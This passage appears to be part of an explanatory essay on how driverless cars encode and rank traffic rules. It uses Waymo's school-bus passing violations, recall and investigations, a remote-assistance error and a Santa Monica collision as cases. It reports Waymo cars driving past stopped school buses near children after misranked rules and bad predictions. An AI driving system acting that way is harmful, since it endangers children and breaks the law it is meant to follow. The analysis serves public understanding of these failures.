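The same rule can therefore require a gap of 22 to 65 metres, depending on assumptions about the brakes and the car ahead. A better world model could help estimate how well the brakes will work on a wet road, but it could not determine whether the law requires drivers to allow for a wall.

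The rule concerns what would happen if the front car braked. This requires only a prediction, even though it sounds counterfactual, because the braking is a possible future event. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did the general calculation in advance, so the car behind only has to measure two speeds and a gap, without simulating that future.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that cars obeying RSS do not collide with the car in front. The proof covers movement along the lane and holds only if the assumed numbers are right. Suppose a car keeps a 22-metre gap because it expects to brake at 6 m/s², but the road is wet and it manages only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will hit it at about 12 m/s (27 mph).

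*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into deontic logic as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. According to the paper, the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper does not cover general traffic law.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Other traffic rules translate easily into temporal logic. Texas law requires drivers who meet a school bus with its signals on to stop, and to wait until the bus moves off, its driver waves them on or the signals go off. If "released" stands for any of these three events, the rule becomes

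G(at_signalling_bus → (stopped U released))

The car needs to recognise the bus, its signals and its driver's gesture. It doesn't need to predict whether a child will step into the road, because legislators decided that drivers should wait either way.

A formula like this doesn't specify what to do when another rule requires the car to move. In 2019, the driverless-car company nuTonomy proposed handling such conflicts with a rulebook, which ranks the rules and gives every possible path a violation score for each one, with zero for full compliance. One path is better than another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one. Violations of lower-ranked rules can never add up to outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one, whereas they could in the vacuum cleaner that added up weighted penalties. Designers can also leave two rules unranked, but then the rulebook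 may not determine which of two paths is better.

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid centre line, and the rulebook ranks "avoid collisions" first, "do not cross the solid line" second and "make progress" third. Waiting violates only the lowest rule, so the car waits until the van leaves, however long that takes. If the designer swaps the last two rules, the car will cross the line whenever doing so saves a few seconds.

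Neither ranking fits the purpose of the line, which is to keep drivers from meeting oncoming traffic. Britain's Highway Code makes an exception that lets a driver cross the line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. A driverless car has to predict more to apply this exception than to obey a plain ban. If it needs 8 seconds to cover 40 metres past the van, and oncoming cars travel at 20 metres per second, it needs 200 metres of clear road. It may also have to predict whether the van is about to leave, since crossing would then be unnecessary. The car can't determine by measurement how long a wait makes crossing "necessary".

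### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

A conflict between rules caused one of the best-documented failures of driverless cars. On 22 September 2025, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near the children and continued past its extended stop arm, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

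Waymo attributed the fault to software features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

These features had been present for some time without causing the problem. The problem began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo did not describe its software's structure in detail, but a rulebook with only two rules would behave the same way.

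Suppose "do not hold up priority vehicles" ranks above "stay stopped for a school bus". This ranking does no harm until the car's predictions get worse. If the car correctly predicts that waiting will delay nobody, waiting and driving on both score zero on the higher rule, so the lower rule decides and the car waits. If it wrongly predicts that waiting will delay the bus by 20 seconds, driving on scores better on the higher rule, so the car drives on.

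By Waymo's account, the fault was in both prediction and planning. Perception was probably not the cause, since the cars had already stopped or were stopping for the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, described the problem differently. He told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. That would be an error of interpretation, because the law requires drivers to stay stopped. A car with either fault would stop and then drive on, so video from the buses could not show which fault was responsible. Waymo's engineers could tell because they had access to the car's internal calculations.

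The case also shows how following a rule can defeat its purpose. People make way for a bus so that it can get where it is going. A school bus with its arm out has stopped deliberately, so driving past doesn't help it move and puts the children at risk.

Waymo changed the ranking so that its cars no longer prioritize making way for other vehicles over waiting for the school bus. A wrong prediction about what the bus will do should therefore no longer make the car drive on. This resembles Schauer's argument for entrenched rules, since the car has to wait whatever it predicts. But if an ambulance comes up behind, the car may have to hold it up, unless the car can pull over without passing the bus.

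### Did the violations stop?

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained in a letter that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). Five of these violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Because the installation took until 17 November, some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

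The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day, but Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

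The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News, or 23, according to Education Week (2026). Another followed on 25 March, and federal investigators added it to their inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations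 since March. That is compatible with NHTSA's finding if the later incidents mostly happened in the winter, and schools were also closed for much of the summer.

None of these counts gives a failure rate. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo's cars account for a tiny share of those passes, but they are also a tiny share of the city's traffic. Comparing them with human drivers would require knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this figure in December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*.

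### When the car asked a person

The causes of the later violations are mostly unknown, and NHTSA's new investigation aims partly to find them. The exception is an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

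The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

This points to a failure of recognition, and a person made the last mistake. The recall had dealt with a different fault, in which the car stopped for the bus but its software then gave priority to something else. The published account does not explain why the car needed the assistant's help or why she answered as she did. The car's cameras may not have picked out the signals clearly, or its software may have detected them with too little confidence to act alone. The assistant may have had a poor view, or the traffic still flowing past the bus may have misled her.

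The law clearly applied, so this was not the kind of borderline case usually resolved by asking a person. The car's safe default was already to stay where it was. A designer could let the assistant's answer make the car more cautious but require stronger evidence before the car drives past a bus. The car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus.

The information NHTSA has requested from Waymo would help separate these causes. It includes video of each incident, along with the car's planned path and its predictions of how other road users would move. If the car wrongly predicted that the bus was about to leave, the fault was in prediction. If it predicted correctly and still planned a path past the bus, the fault was in planning or in how engineers had written the rule. NHTSA also asks when Waymo thinks its cars may lawfully pass a stopped bus, which would show how Waymo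 interprets the rule.

### Other recalls

Waymo has recalled its cars for several other failures in 2026. In May, NHTSA published a recall because cars could slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. A June recall concerned construction zones, and NHTSA describes the planned remedy as software that detects these zones and avoids entering them. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

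| Failure | Where the evidence points | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into standing water | Prediction or planning, since the cars slowed first | Whether they misjudged the depth or accepted the risk |
| Entering construction zones | Recognition, since the remedy adds detection | Whether cars also entered zones they had detected |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | No single stage | Whether the cars missed the closure or misread it |
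| Moving off despite a police signal | A stage after the first recognition, if the cars had stopped for the signal | Whether they lost track of the officer, misread a gesture or ranked another rule higher |

Waymo's temporary measures for standing water and construction zones restricted where its cars could go, by adding limits for bad weather and for freeways. These measures did not rely on better judgment, since a car can apply such limits without estimating the depth of a puddle.

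### What would a careful driver have done?

After one crash, Waymo made a fully counterfactual comparison between its car and a human driver. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Education Week, the company also claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

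This compares the car with a competent person, the baseline that Krakovna and colleagues found hard to define. Here, that baseline depends on when the comparison begins. Waymo's figure is for a driver in the same situation, presumably also going 17 mph. But a careful driver might already have slowed down because children were arriving at school.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the Waymo car from 17 mph to 6 would have stopped a car travelling at √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, in the same distance. A car doing 15 mph that braked just as hard from the same spot would therefore have stopped before it reached her. The Waymo car reduced the harm compared with a driver who reacts more slowly, but caused it compared with one who approached 2 mph slower.

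NHTSA opened an investigation into the collision. The hard braking suggests that the car detected the child and responded quickly. The remaining dispute is over how slowly the car had to go to meet its duty to drive carefully near a school. A simulation can't settle that until somebody chooses which driver to compare the car with.

### Testing rare cases in a world model

School buses also show why companies can't rely on staged tests. In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours to test two of its cars. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed.

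A test of that size could easily miss the fault. If a car fails at one bus in a thousand, it has a 90% chance of passing 100 buses without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure, as varied as those on real roads.

Companies therefore also test their software in simulators, and some now use learned world models for this. Wayve, a British company, has built a series of models called GAIA that generate driving video. Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move through. Waymo's model produces camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can use it to create scenes that the cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the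 road. They can also change what the car did on a real drive to see what might have happened if it had gone ahead instead of giving way.

Such a replay has to keep other drivers' intentions the same, but a recording seldom reveals them, so the model has to infer them. If a van driver slowed down because she saw a child, but the model infers that she slowed for the Waymo car, the replay may show her speeding up when the Waymo car holds back. World models of robot arms also tend to show tasks succeeding when they should fail, and a driving model trained mostly on uneventful trips could have a similar bias.

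The test also has to measure the right kind of failure. Waymo reported no collisions in the incidents behind its school-bus recall, so a simulator that counted only collisions would probably have passed the faulty software. To catch the fault, engineers would have had to program the simulator to check whether the car stayed stopped until the bus signaled that it could go. They would also have had to think to test that rule together with the rule about making way for priority vehicles.
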